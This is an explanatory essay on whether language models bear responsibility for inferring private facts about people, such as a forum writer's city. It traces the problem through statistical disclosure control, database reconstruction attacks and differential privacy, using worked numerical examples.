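# Can a model be held responsible for inferring a fact it never saw?

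## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can correctly infer private facts about people that appear nowhere in their training data. An often-used example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). A user of a pseudonymous forum complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". From that comment alone, GPT-4 inferred that the writer lives in Melbourne. In a hook turn, a driver turning right starts from the left-hand lane and waits for the cross street's lights. Few cities ask motorists to do this, and Melbourne is the best known of them. The comment names no city, and no document in GPT-4's training data said where its writer lived.

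The researchers wrote the comment themselves, modeling it on real ones, to avoid exposing anyone. It is an illustration and doesn't show how often models get such things right. Their experiment used real Reddit profiles.

It isn't obvious that anything went wrong here. The writer published the clue, and the company that built the model never held a record of where the writer lives. But the writer chose a forum without real names, and a stranger now knows their city. Knowing the city can help identify someone. Staab and colleagues point out that a few facts such as location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out half the US population. *Profiling for Pennies*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), discusses a longer version of the comment, in which the writer also complains about the price of size 34D and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these extra clues, a model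 can infer that the writer is a woman aged 45 to 50. According to the National Law Review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned that models, or the people using them, might disclose facts inferred in this way.

### Training data, weights and prompts

A language model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Even a small model has around a billion of them. Developers run training data, mostly text from the web, through the model and gradually adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in the text. When training ends, they normally fix the weights. The finished model doesn't contain the training documents as searchable files, but the documents have influenced its weights. Mostly that influence is general, such as an association between Melbourne and trams. Sometimes it is so specific that the model can reproduce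 a passage it was trained on, which is called memorization.

A prompt is the text a trained model receives when someone uses it, and it doesn't change the model's weights. It contains the user's question, often some standing instructions from the company that runs the product, and any documents or search results that the user or the product adds. Staab and colleagues built their prompts from a fixed opening, the forum comments and a fixed ending, and asked for guesses about the commenter and the reasoning behind them.

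So the Melbourne answer combined the comment in the prompt with general knowledge about hook turns in the weights. Neither contained the fact that this person lives in Melbourne.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) explains two words that cause confusion in this literature. Engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model, while privacy researchers use it to mean drawing a conclusion about a person. A chatbot's "memory" is usually a store of notes from earlier conversations that the product puts back into the prompt, which is unrelated to memorization in the weights.

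### How a clue sharpens a guess

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the hook turn is as evidence. If a forum has 100,000 users and 1,000 of them live in Melbourne, a user about whom nothing else is known has a 1 percent chance of living there. Statisticians call this starting figure the prior. It requires no data about the particular user, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring what the clue adds.

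Now suppose that 50 of the Melbourne users mention hook turns, and so do 50 of the other 99,000. Taipei's scooter riders also make hook turns, as do cyclists in many places. Half of the 100 people who mention them live in Melbourne, so a mention raises the estimated chance that a user lives there from 1 percent to 50 percent.

The general rule, Bayes' rule, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × how many times likelier the clue is if the guess is true

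Before the user mentions hook turns, the odds that they are from Melbourne are 1 to 99. A Melbourne user is 99 times as likely as any other user to mention hook turns (5 percent against about 0.05 percent), so the mention raises the odds to 1 to 1. Each further clue multiplies the odds in the same way. If half of the Melbourne users who mention hook turns also mention trams, and a tenth of the other users who mention hook turns do, then a mention of trams raises the odds to 5 to 1, or about 83 percent.

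A language model doesn't necessarily do this calculation, but the calculation measures how much the clue helps any guesser, human or machine. The writer supplied only the clue. The factor of 99 comes from a pattern in how other people in different cities write about traffic, so deleting all of the writer's own posts from the training data would barely change it. At 83 percent, one such answer in six is wrong, though its wording may not show the error.

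Statistical agencies faced this problem decades before language models existed. They distinguish inferential disclosure, which lets someone guess more accurately, from identity disclosure, which reveals whose record is whose, and attribute disclosure, which reveals a sensitive fact about a particular person.

### Four routes to a private fact

The hook-turn answer is only one way a private fact can end up on a user's screen. The simplest alternative is recall. For example, someone's phone number appears in the training data, a user types the words that came before it there, and the model continues with the number. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe the model in this role as a data-store. Staab and colleagues stress that recall can only reach what was in the training data. If the developer removes the number before training, the model can't recall it.

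Search works differently, because the fact sits on a web page and the product fetches it when the user asks. Mireshghallah and Li give an example in which ChatGPT's "deep research" feature, which browses the web at length before answering, found the name of somebody's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Many websites ask for a pet's name to recover a password. The user does not have to start the search. In *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a mother shared a video of herself and her daughter singing, and Meta's assistant began prompting her to look into information about her family. Cleaning the training data does not prevent this kind of exposure, since the page is still online.

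A model can also combine facts scattered across its training data, with none of them in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), the experimenters trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements giving the distances between known cities and a place they called "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, and the experimenters added noise to the distances so that the model could not simply match them with figures it had memorized. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about what people commonly eat there, although no single document had said the city was Paris. The hidden fact was a place rather than a secret about a person, and the ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models. The experiment is therefore evidence that models can infer facts this way, but it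 is little evidence of how often they can infer private ones. It does mean that a developer can remove every statement of a fact from the training data and still leave the fact recoverable.

The hook turn is an example of inference from the prompt. Monteiro and colleagues give a more everyday one, in which Alice asks a chatbot to help with a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She says nothing about her position at work, her relationship with the manager or her health, yet a model can plausibly infer something about all three. The email alone contains little information about them, so the inference depends on knowledge of how workplaces function and how people write to their bosses.

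Real cases often combine search and inference. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a student posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, with the personal details masked, and mentions that it is their first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. An AI agent looks up which university is in that city, infers that the student should appear in the conference's public list of accepted papers, finds the list by searching, and identifies the student by name.

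Researchers have studied some of these routes much more than others. Mireshghallah and Li used a model to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 48.4 percent dealt with leakage of training data, 5.8 percent with inferring people's attributes, and 0.2 percent with gathering facts by search. Most of the rest dealt with leaks of users' own chats. The categories are less distinct than these percentages imply, because the first also includes attacks called "attribute inference".

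### What "responsible" can mean, and for whom

The question of who is responsible for the Melbourne answer can mean several things, and each can have a different answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*, to distinguish the meanings of "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI systems.

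The weakest sense of responsibility is causal. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. Here the conditions are the comment, a model that has learned some facts about traffic, and a stranger's request to guess where the writer lives. The answer requires all three. By this test the writer is a cause of their own exposure, which shows how little follows from causation alone.

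According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts set three conditions for blame: a causal link to the outcome, the ability to foresee it, and the freedom to have acted otherwise. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a duty, or of the care that others could expect. The writer is hardly to blame, since few people would foresee that a traffic term reveals a city. The large developers could not easily claim ignorance from 2023 on, because Staab and colleagues sent their data to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing. Knowing about the problem does not settle whether they could have prevented it.

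Legal liability means that a court can impose a penalty or order compensation. For negligence, which underlies many civil claims in common-law countries, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Someone can be liable without being to blame, as when an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024) allows for vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. The two views are compatible if the harm can be caused by someone other than the person held liable, such as the employee in this example.

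The remaining sense is duty, which concerns future conduct. A developer might have a duty to design a model so that it declines to guess where strangers live, even if no one has yet been harmed. Porter and colleagues suggest that, to be reasonable to assign, such a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable in practice, and compatible with the holder's other duties. Much of the argument over inferred facts is about whether the duty is achievable, because a model that can understand a complaint about an intersection in Melbourne can usually also infer that the intersection is in Melbourne.

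Several parties could bear responsibility in one or more of these senses:

- The developer trains the model, chooses the training data, and influences which requests the model refuses.
- The deployer builds the model into a product, writes the standing instructions and decides whether it can search the web. Often this is the same company.
- The user asks. Chen and colleagues picture a stranger who starts from a name and an affiliation, and whose purpose may be anything from harassment to screening job candidates.
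- The source of the clues published them, usually for some innocent reason. It may be a university newsletter announcing scholarship winners, or it may be the very person whom the fact concerns.

These roles can overlap. When Alice asks for help with her email, she is the user, the source of the clues and the person they are about, and the only other parties are companies.

With so many contributors, each can blame another. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

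The traditional reason for not holding the model itself responsible appears on a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023): "a computer can never be held accountable". Porter and colleagues explain that no legal system recognizes AI systems as legal persons, so a court cannot fine one. They also hold that AI systems are not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act differently, and report that most philosophers share this conclusion, if not always the argument. A model can be responsible in the sense that it causes something or has a task. Calling it responsible in any stronger sense is usually shorthand for saying that the people and institutions that built, deployed or used it are responsible.

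The shorthand does some harm when it lets a company avoid blame by pointing to the complexity of its own system. Porter and colleagues warn equally against the opposite error of putting all the blame on the nearest human. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. When a model infers a fact, the nearest human is the person who typed the question. The comparison is imperfect because that person may be a stalker who wants the address the model infers, whereas no safety driver wants a crash.

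### Two privacy goals

A developer that accepts some duty to design against private disclosures still has to choose a goal. Under the memorization goal, a model must not retain and give out particular training examples. Google DeepMind states this as the purpose of *VaultGemma*, a small open model. Under the inference goal, a model must not give out private facts it can work out about a person, even if it was never trained on that person's data.

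## Statistical agencies distinguish three kinds of disclosure, 1977 to 1993

Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau promise people confidentiality, then publish tables made from their answers. *Private Lives and Public Policies* (1993), a National Research Council report on access to US government data, points out that people can refuse most surveys, so an agency that loses their trust may be unable to collect the data it needs. Where the law requires an answer, as in the census, people can evade the question or lie. The report also mentions a study of draft evaders living abroad that never took place because the researchers couldn't convince the men that they would stay anonymous.

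An agency that promises confidentiality has to know what would break that promise, and the law gave little guidance. The US census statute forbids any publication from which someone could identify the data that a particular person supplied. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), rules like this, read literally, would stop most official statistics. If a table shows that a third of a village is over 65, strangers can make a slightly better guess at any villager's age. The best-known earlier definition of disclosure, by the statistician Ivan Fellegi in 1972, was narrower. Under it, disclosure occurred only if a user of the data both recognized someone in them and learned something new about that person.

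### Dalenius's definition

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius, who was advising the committee, proposed a much broader definition. Under it, a disclosure has taken place if the released statistics make it possible to determine some characteristic of a person more accurately than is possible without them.

This definition has no threshold, so raising the accuracy of a guess from 50 to 51 percent counts as disclosure, even if nobody finds the person's record. Dalenius also counted inferences about people outside the surveyed group and about characteristics the survey never asked about. For example, suppose a health survey finds that nearly all of a factory's former welders have damaged hearing. Anyone who knows that a man welded there can now guess that his hearing is poor, even if he refused to take part. If damaged hearing usually brings a compensation payment, they can also guess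 that he received one, although the survey asked nothing about money.

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology adopted the definition but did not want agencies to prevent everything it covers, since that would end a large share of their publications. It wanted a wide net for finding possible disclosures, from which an agency would pick out the unacceptable ones. (Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, later proved that no useful database can avoid them all.)

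In one of the committee's odder examples of disclosure, an agency reports that six companies sold a total of $1,000,000 worth of goods. One company knows that it sold $750,000 itself, so the other five sold $250,000. The agency has also announced that it withholds any total if one or two companies account for more than 80 percent of it. Since the agency published this total, no two companies can have sold more than $800,000 together, so none of the other five can have sold more than $50,000. They can only reach $250,000 if each sold exactly $50,000. The company can therefore use the agency's own privacy rule to work out five confidential figures. Agencies often keep the numbers in such rules secret.

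### From a definition to a measure

Under Dalenius's definition, a table either discloses something or does not, and almost any useful table does. The statisticians George Duncan and Diane Lambert made disclosure a matter of degree. As the National Research Council describes their 1986 work, they measured it by how much a release changes someone's uncertainty about a hidden value. They also showed that some common rules of thumb fit this framework. For example, many agencies would not publish a table in which nearly all of a group, or almost none of it, fell into one cell, which amounts to requiring that a minimum of uncertainty remain after publication.

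How much a table reduces uncertainty is different from how much uncertainty remains after publication. If everyone already knows that a village's farmers are poor, a table confirming it reduces uncertainty very little, but it still fails a rule that requires enough uncertainty to remain.

The 1993 report, whose lead author was also Duncan, divided disclosure into three kinds. Identity disclosure reveals whose record is whose, and attribute disclosure reveals a sensitive fact about a particular person. Inferential disclosure is essentially Dalenius's definition under a new name.

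### One town's incomes

Suppose an agency counts the 100 working adults of a small town and publishes their yearly incomes. The figures are invented.

| Occupation | Under $40,000 | $40,000 to $79,999 | $80,000 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus drivers | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Teachers | 1 | 18 | 1 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 39 | 20 | 8 | 67 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

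Ruth teaches part time, and a colleague knows that she earns less than $40,000. The colleague can therefore tell that the 1 at the start of the teachers' row is Ruth, which is identity disclosure. So far it does no harm, because the colleague had to know Ruth's income to find her. But if the agency then publishes a table of teachers by income and health, the only entry for a low-paid teacher reveals Ruth's health.

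Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, give an example from the 2001 UK census. One area had 184 residents, and only one was a man aged 85 or over. Publishing a further table without protection would have shown his neighbors that he was in poor health and had a limiting long-term illness.

A combination of common traits can make someone unique. The National Research Council cites work by Bethlehem and colleagues (1990) on a region of the Netherlands where 23,485 households consisted of a father, a mother and two children. The parents' ages and the children's ages and sexes made 68 percent of these households unique.

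The town's dentist is subject to both identity and attribute disclosure. Everyone knows who she is, so they can tell that the single entry in the dentist row is hers and that she earns at least $80,000.

All 12 bus drivers are in the same income band, so anyone who knows that a neighbor is one of them can learn that he earns between $40,000 and $79,999, even without knowing which entry is his. This is attribute disclosure without identity disclosure, and removing names or hiding small counts does not prevent it.

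The teachers' row allows only a good guess. Suppose people already knew that half the town's workers earn between $40,000 and $79,999. The table raises the chance that a teacher does from 1 in 2 to 18 in 20, which is inferential disclosure. One simple measure of uncertainty, in the spirit of Duncan and Lambert, is the chance that the best available guess is wrong. It falls from 50 percent to 10 percent for a teacher and to zero for a bus driver. For the 67 people grouped as "everyone else", it falls to 42 percent, because the best guess is now that they earn under $40,000. By Dalenius's definition, the table discloses something about all 100 workers, and also about a teacher who moves to the town a month later, if the school pays newcomers on the same scale.

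An insider may be certain of something an outsider can only guess. If Ruth and the one highly paid teacher compare incomes, they know the band of each of the other 18. The 1978 committee called such a group a coalition.

### Why agencies let people guess

Agencies have usually tried to prevent identity and attribute disclosure. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, US federal guidance written in 1994 and revised in 2004, includes a primer, *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, that describes the Social Security Administration's rules. The administration bars any table in which a single cell equals the total of its row or column. It also bars tables that place someone's monthly benefit within a range of less than $50. In the primer's example, one county has two beneficiaries, both in the $40 to $59 band, and another has 16, all between $40 and $79. Neither row can appear. Merging the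 two counties would still leave a range of $40 to $79, so the remedy is to merge each with a county where benefits vary more.

The same remedy partly works for the invented town. Merging the bus drivers with the teachers gives a row of 1, 30 and 1, so nobody can now be certain what a bus driver earns. But 30 of the 32 people in the row, or 94 percent, are in the middle band, so the agency has only replaced an attribute disclosure with a strong inference.

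The primer gives two reasons why some agencies accept this. People use statistics to find relationships, so an agency that treated every inference as a disclosure could publish very little. Inferences also predict how groups behave, so they often predict individual values poorly. The primer's example is the link between income and home prices. Since home prices are generally public, a stranger who knows the link can estimate a homeowner's income, though perhaps not very well.

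The argument from usefulness holds however accurate the guesses are. A table of teachers' pay that didn't help anyone guess what a teacher earns would contain no information about teachers' pay. The claim that such guesses are poor depends on the data, and it is false for the merged row. The primer makes an exception for such cases, saying that unusually close statistical associations remain a concern. It also tells agencies to look closely at some regression models, which are formulas that predict one characteristic from others. If the only inputs are categories such as sex and occupation, and the model allows for every combination of them, its prediction for each combination is the average for the people in it. If a combination contains only one person, the prediction is that person's actual value.

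The 1993 National Research Council panel wanted a narrower definition of disclosure for the law than for statisticians. It thought that Fellegi's definition, which requires both recognition and new information, was closest to what people ordinarily mean by disclosure and a reasonable basis for legislation. It saw inferential disclosure as a tool for agencies examining their own risks. The US confidentiality law of 2002, quoted in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, is similarly narrow. It protects information in "identifiable form", meaning a form that lets someone reasonably infer the identity of the respondent it applies to. That wording covers inferences about who a respondent is, so it would not seem to cover a better guess at the income of a teacher whose answers stay hidden.

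### The case for putting inference first

Shlomo (2018) disagrees with this order of priorities in *Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, arguing that inferential disclosure is the main risk and that identity and attribute disclosure are components of it. Her reason is partly practical. Agencies used to decide which tables to print, so staff could check that nobody would learn anything by subtracting one from another. Online tools that let users design their own tables remove that check. Two tables may each cover thousands of people and look safe, but if they differ by one person, subtracting one from the other gives that person's data.

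Few dispute that inferential disclosure contains the other kinds. The 1993 report called it the most general of the three, and recognizing the dentist's entry is an inference made with certainty. The disagreement is over how much of the category an agency should guard against. Shlomo's definition is narrower than Dalenius's, because it covers only learning new attributes with a high degree of confidence. A change in confidence from 50 to 51 percent would not count. A regression model that predicts very well might, and she points out that it could harm someone who was never in the data. The agency could truthfully tell that person that it had broken no promise to them, because it never collected their answers, but they would still have been harmed.

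The dispute is harder to settle because authors draw the line between attribute and inferential disclosure in different places. The American Statistical Association repeats the 1993 definitions in a glossary but warns that such terms are not universally agreed on. In *Disclosure Avoidance and the Census*, the U.S. Census Bureau gives a case like that of the bus drivers, in which a report that all members of an ethnic group live in one region carries a high risk of attribute disclosure and a low risk of identity disclosure. The federal primer includes identification of the person in its definition of attribute disclosure, which seems to exclude such cases, yet its Social Security example treats them as violations. The primer's definition also covers values that someone can closely estimate. Hundepool and colleagues go further in their introduction. They name only identity and attribute disclosure,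 and they count an estimated value as attribute disclosure if someone can attach it to a respondent. In their glossary, however, they list inferential disclosure separately and repeat the two American reasons for not worrying about it.

The definition of attribute disclosure determines whether the agency may publish the merged row of bus drivers and teachers. If the definition includes close estimates, a 94 percent chance may be close enough to count, and the agency would have to redesign the table. If it requires certainty, the agency can treat the 94 percent chance as a tolerable inference. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology had left this decision to each agency in 1978. Its formula for probability-based disclosure included lower and upper limits on the share of a group that one cell could hold, but an agency that saw no need for protection could set them at 0 and 100 percent.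 Statisticians have since disagreed about the same boundary when deciding whether a prediction of someone's race from census tables is a disclosure.

European agencies now try to stop readers from inferring a fact about someone with certainty, but are relaxed about inferences that are only probable. Hundepool and colleagues call group attribute disclosure, the bus drivers' problem, a "much neglected threat". Their example is a table in which all six married people work full time. The zeros in the rest of the row reveal what the group has in common, so they advise agencies to make the zeros ambiguous. One way is the cell key method, which makes small random changes to the counts. The same cell gets the same change wherever it appears, so users can't cancel out the noise by requesting a table repeatedly. In the invented town, the method might change the bus drivers' row from 0, 12 and 0 to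 1, 12 and 1. Readers could no longer be sure what any driver earns, but they would still see 12 of 14 drivers, or 86 percent, in the middle band.

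## Reconstruction, the limits of secrecy and differential privacy, 2003 to 2016

Small random changes to a table, like those of the cell key method, can hide one bus driver's income, but this is harder when an agency publishes thousands of tables from the same data. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the changes must be if an attacker can see the answers to many counting questions about the same people. If the changes are too small, the attacker can recover individual records by solving for the data that would produce the published statistics, an attack called database reconstruction.

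### Four patients and three questions

Suppose a clinic has four patients, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, and everyone knows who they are. Each patient has one secret bit, which is 1 if they have diabetes and 0 if they don't. The clinic truthfully answers questions about how many patients in a group have diabetes, but only if the group includes at least three patients, so that nobody can ask about one person. An attacker asks three questions.

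| How many of these patients have diabetes? | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Dev | 1 |
| Ana, Cleo, Dev | 2 |
| Ben, Cleo, Dev | 1 |

Replacing Ben with Cleo raises the count from 1 to 2, so Cleo has diabetes and Ben doesn't. Only one of Ben, Cleo and Dev has diabetes, and that is Cleo, so Dev doesn't have it either. One of Ana, Ben and Dev has it, which must be Ana, so the attacker now knows whether each of the four has diabetes.

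Noise makes the secrets harder to work out. If the clinic had warned that each answer might be off by one in either direction, 11 of the 16 possible combinations of secrets would have fitted the same three answers. Dinur and Nissim showed that such noise stops protecting the secrets as the number of questions grows, unless the noise grows too.

### How much error is enough

Dwork, Smith and colleagues give a short version of the proof in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have diabetes, and it reports how many have diabetes in every possible group of these patients, with each count off by at most 10. The attacker goes through every possible list of 1,000 bits and keeps one that agrees with all the reported counts to within 10. At least one such list must exist, because the true list meets this condition.

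Any list that passes this test is wrong about at most 40 patients. One of the questions covers exactly the 700 patients without diabetes. The true count is 0, so the clinic's answer is at most 10. The list's count is within 10 of that answer, so the list marks at most 20 of the 700 as diabetic. Another question covers exactly the 300 patients with diabetes. The clinic's answer is at least 290, so the list marks at least 280 of them and misses at most 20. The attacker doesn't need to know which two questions these are, because the list fits the answers to all of them.

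In general, if no answer is off by more than a fraction α of the database, the attacker gets at most a fraction 4α of the secrets wrong. Dwork, Smith and colleagues call a release "blatantly nonprivate" if an attacker can get nine secrets in ten right. That happens whenever α is below 1/40, which is an error of 25 patients in a database of 1,000.

No clinic answers 2^1000 questions, and no computer could search that many lists, so Dinur and Nissim also considered attackers with realistic computing power. Such an attacker needs only about as many questions as there are people in the database, but the errors in the answers have to be smaller, well below the square root of the number of people. For a database of a million people, the square root is 1,000, or a tenth of a percent. Below that level, according to *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues,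 2017), the attacker can recover the database with perhaps 0.01 percent of the entries wrong.

An agency can avoid this problem by answering fewer questions. In follow-up work, Dinur, Nissim and others showed that if the number of questions stays well below the number of people, the agency can protect everyone with noise smaller than the ordinary sampling error of a survey of that many people. But it has to choose which statistics to make accurate, because it can't publish one noisy table from which people can later get accurate answers to any question they like.

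The attack works on any list of secrets, including a random one. If the clinic had recorded a coin toss for each patient, nobody could have predicted the tosses from general knowledge about patients, yet the attacker would have recovered nearly all of them. Unlike inferring that someone who mentions hook turns lives in Melbourne, reconstruction doesn't rely on a pattern that holds for people in general, and it couldn't expose a patient whose record was missing from the database.

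The privacy consultant Ted recalls in *Research highlights* that people outside universities largely ignored the result for years, until the US Census Bureau ran a reconstruction attack on its own 2010 tables.

### Terry Gross's height

Dinur and Nissim had shown that an agency can publish too much. Dalenius's goal was that a release should tell nobody anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork argued in *Differential Privacy* that no useful release can meet this goal, even if the agency publishes less or adds more noise.

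In her example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio host, is sensitive, and a database gives the average heights of women by nationality. An attacker knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker can learn little about her height from that alone, but if the database gives the Lithuanian average as 66 inches, the attacker can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall.

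The attacker would learn Gross's height even if she had never answered a survey and wasn't in the database. Removing any one Lithuanian woman from the database wouldn't help either, since the average would hardly change.

The height example might be a special case, so Dwork and Moni Naor proved a more general result. Their proof uses the published statistics as the key to a code. Suppose Gross's bank PIN is 7316, and the last four digits of some population count in the database are 2050. Someone who knows both writes a note giving the sum of the PIN and those four digits as 9366, ignoring any fifth digit. Without the database, the note doesn't help anyone learn the PIN, because every PIN is still possible. Anyone with access to the database can subtract 2050 to get the PIN. The proof does the same for almost any secret and any way of protecting the database. It works even if the published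 answers are noisy, because the same key can be extracted from slightly different versions of the same numbers.

The proof assumes that the database is useful, meaning that its answers tell people things they couldn't have predicted. A database that publishes nothing, or only random numbers, is perfectly safe. Dwork contrasts publishing statistics with encryption, where the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A statistical agency can't separate its readers from its attackers this way, because they are the same people.

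The note about the PIN is contrived, because its writer already knows the PIN and could have revealed it directly. The height example is more natural, since someone might know how two heights compare without knowing either. The theorem implies that a harmful piece of background knowledge exists for every useful release, but not that anybody has it. It also doesn't measure how often published averages cause harm. Still, it means that an agency can't honestly promise, without conditions, that its statistics will reveal nothing about anyone.

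### Differential privacy

Dwork's answer was to change the promise. An agency can't guarantee that Gross will come to no harm, but it can guarantee that joining the database will add very little to her risk. This is the idea behind differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith had published a few months earlier under the name "indistinguishability". A procedure M, which uses some randomness to turn data into a release, is ε-differentially private if

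Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible releases. Here e is about 2.718. Either dataset can go first, so the rule limits the ratio of the two probabilities in both directions. If ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal and the release can't depend on the data at all. If ε is 0.5, then e^ε is about 1.65, so nothing the agency might publish is more than 1.65 times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. The procedure need not produce a table. It can also be the training of a model, as with Google DeepMind's VaultGemma.

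The agency has to add randomness to its answers because exact answers never satisfy the rule. If changing Ana's record moves a count from 40 to 41, an exact release of "41" is certain with the changed record and impossible with the original, and no finite ε allows that difference.

Social scientists were already randomizing survey answers in the 1960s, when S. L. Warner proposed a way of asking about embarrassing or illegal behavior. Each respondent uses a coin or a spinner to decide whether to give the true answer or the opposite one, with a fixed probability of telling the truth. For ε = 0.5, that probability is about 62 percent. Nobody can be sure what a particular "yes" means, but the researchers know the rate of false answers and can correct the total for it. The drawback is that the corrected total is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 200 people in a survey of 10,000.

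If people trust an agency with their true answers, it can add noise to the total instead. The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are the most likely. For a count at ε = 0.5, the probability falls by a factor of 1.65 for each further step of one in either direction. One person can change the count by at most one, and so can change the probability of any published figure by at most that factor, as the definition requires. The standard deviation is now about 3 rather than 200, and it stays the same whether the count covers a hundred people or a million.

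### How far a 10 percent guess can move

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Ana has diabetes and already knows every other record in a large database. Forty of the other patients have the disease, so the true count is either 40 or 41. The attacker's baseline estimate, from general knowledge, is a 10 percent chance that Ana has it, or odds of 1 to 9.

When the clinic publishes a noisy count at ε = 0.5, Bayes' rule tells the attacker to multiply the odds by how many times likelier that figure is if Ana has diabetes. Differential privacy caps this factor at 1.65, so

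odds after the release ≤ 1.65 × 1/9 ≈ 0.183

which is a chance of 0.183 / 1.183, or 15.5 percent. In the other direction, the odds can fall to 1/9 divided by 1.65, a chance of 6.3 percent. With Laplace noise, any published figure of 41 or more takes the attacker all the way up to 15.5 percent, and any figure of 40 or less takes them all the way down to 6.3. Even at the top of this range, someone who concluded that Ana has diabetes would be wrong more than five times in six.

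The protection weakens quickly as ε grows.

| ε | Lowest the 10 percent guess can go | Highest it can go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 94.3% |

The mathematics does not determine which row is acceptable. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues describe the choice of ε as a matter of policy. The protection a given ε provides also depends on which version of the definition an agency uses. In one version, neighboring datasets differ in the contents of one record. In another, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under this second version, changing a record counts as two steps, removing the old one and adding the new one, so a guarantee of 0.5 may allow the attacker the range in the row for 1.

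Each further release weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the clinic answers ten questions that all involve Ana's diabetes, at ε = 0.5 each, the total is 5 and the attacker's 10 percent could become 94.3. Differential privacy deals with the problem that Dinur and Nissim found by keeping count of this total, so an agency that wants to answer many questions must either add more noise to each answer or accept a larger total. Some tables add no more to the total than a single count does. In a table of occupation by income, for example, each person falls into just one cell, so adding or removing someone changes only one count, by one.

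### What a study reveals about a smoker

The bound in the last example applies to an attacker who knows every record but one. Most people who use statistics know far less, so they can learn much more from them.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the attacker knows that Alice smokes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker is her insurer. It does not know that smoking is dangerous, so it puts her risk of lung cancer at 5 percent, the same as anyone's. A study of 2,000 smokers then finds that 300 of them (15 percent) have had the disease. Differentially private noise at ε = 0.5 would typically change that figure by about 0.1 percentage points, and Alice's own record could change it by about 0.05. The insurer therefore raises its estimate to about 15 percent, and would do so whether or not she took part.

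This doesn't break the rule, even though going from 5 to 15 percent multiplies the odds by about 3.4 and the limit at ε = 0.5 is 1.65. Differential privacy limits only what anyone learns from Alice's record, and the insurer learned about her from the other smokers. An attacker who knew everyone else's record would already have counted the cancers among those smokers and arrived at 15 percent before the study came out.

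By Dalenius's definition, the study has disclosed something about her. Dwork wrote that "a bad disclosure can still occur" under differential privacy, but that the person's presence in the data will not cause it. Dwork, Smith and colleagues discuss the smoking case under the heading "The Attack that Isn't". They don't regard it as a breach of privacy, because researchers can learn such facts without her data, and learning them is the purpose of statistics.

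The statistical agencies had defended inferential disclosure in much the same way, but added that inferences about individuals tend to be poor. Under differential privacy, whether an inference is allowed depends on whose data it comes from, however accurate it is. If the invented town had 1,200 bus drivers instead of 12, all earning between $40,000 and $79,999, a differentially private table would show about 1,200 in the middle band and roughly zero on either side. Anyone could then tell, with near certainty, which band a particular driver was in. European agencies would call this group attribute disclosure and try to prevent it. Differential privacy allows it because leaving out any one driver would make no difference.

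### When relatives are in the data

Alice has little in common with the other smokers in the study, but members of a family can be so alike that one person's record nearly reveals another's. In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected to differential privacy on these grounds. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces their objection through the later literature.

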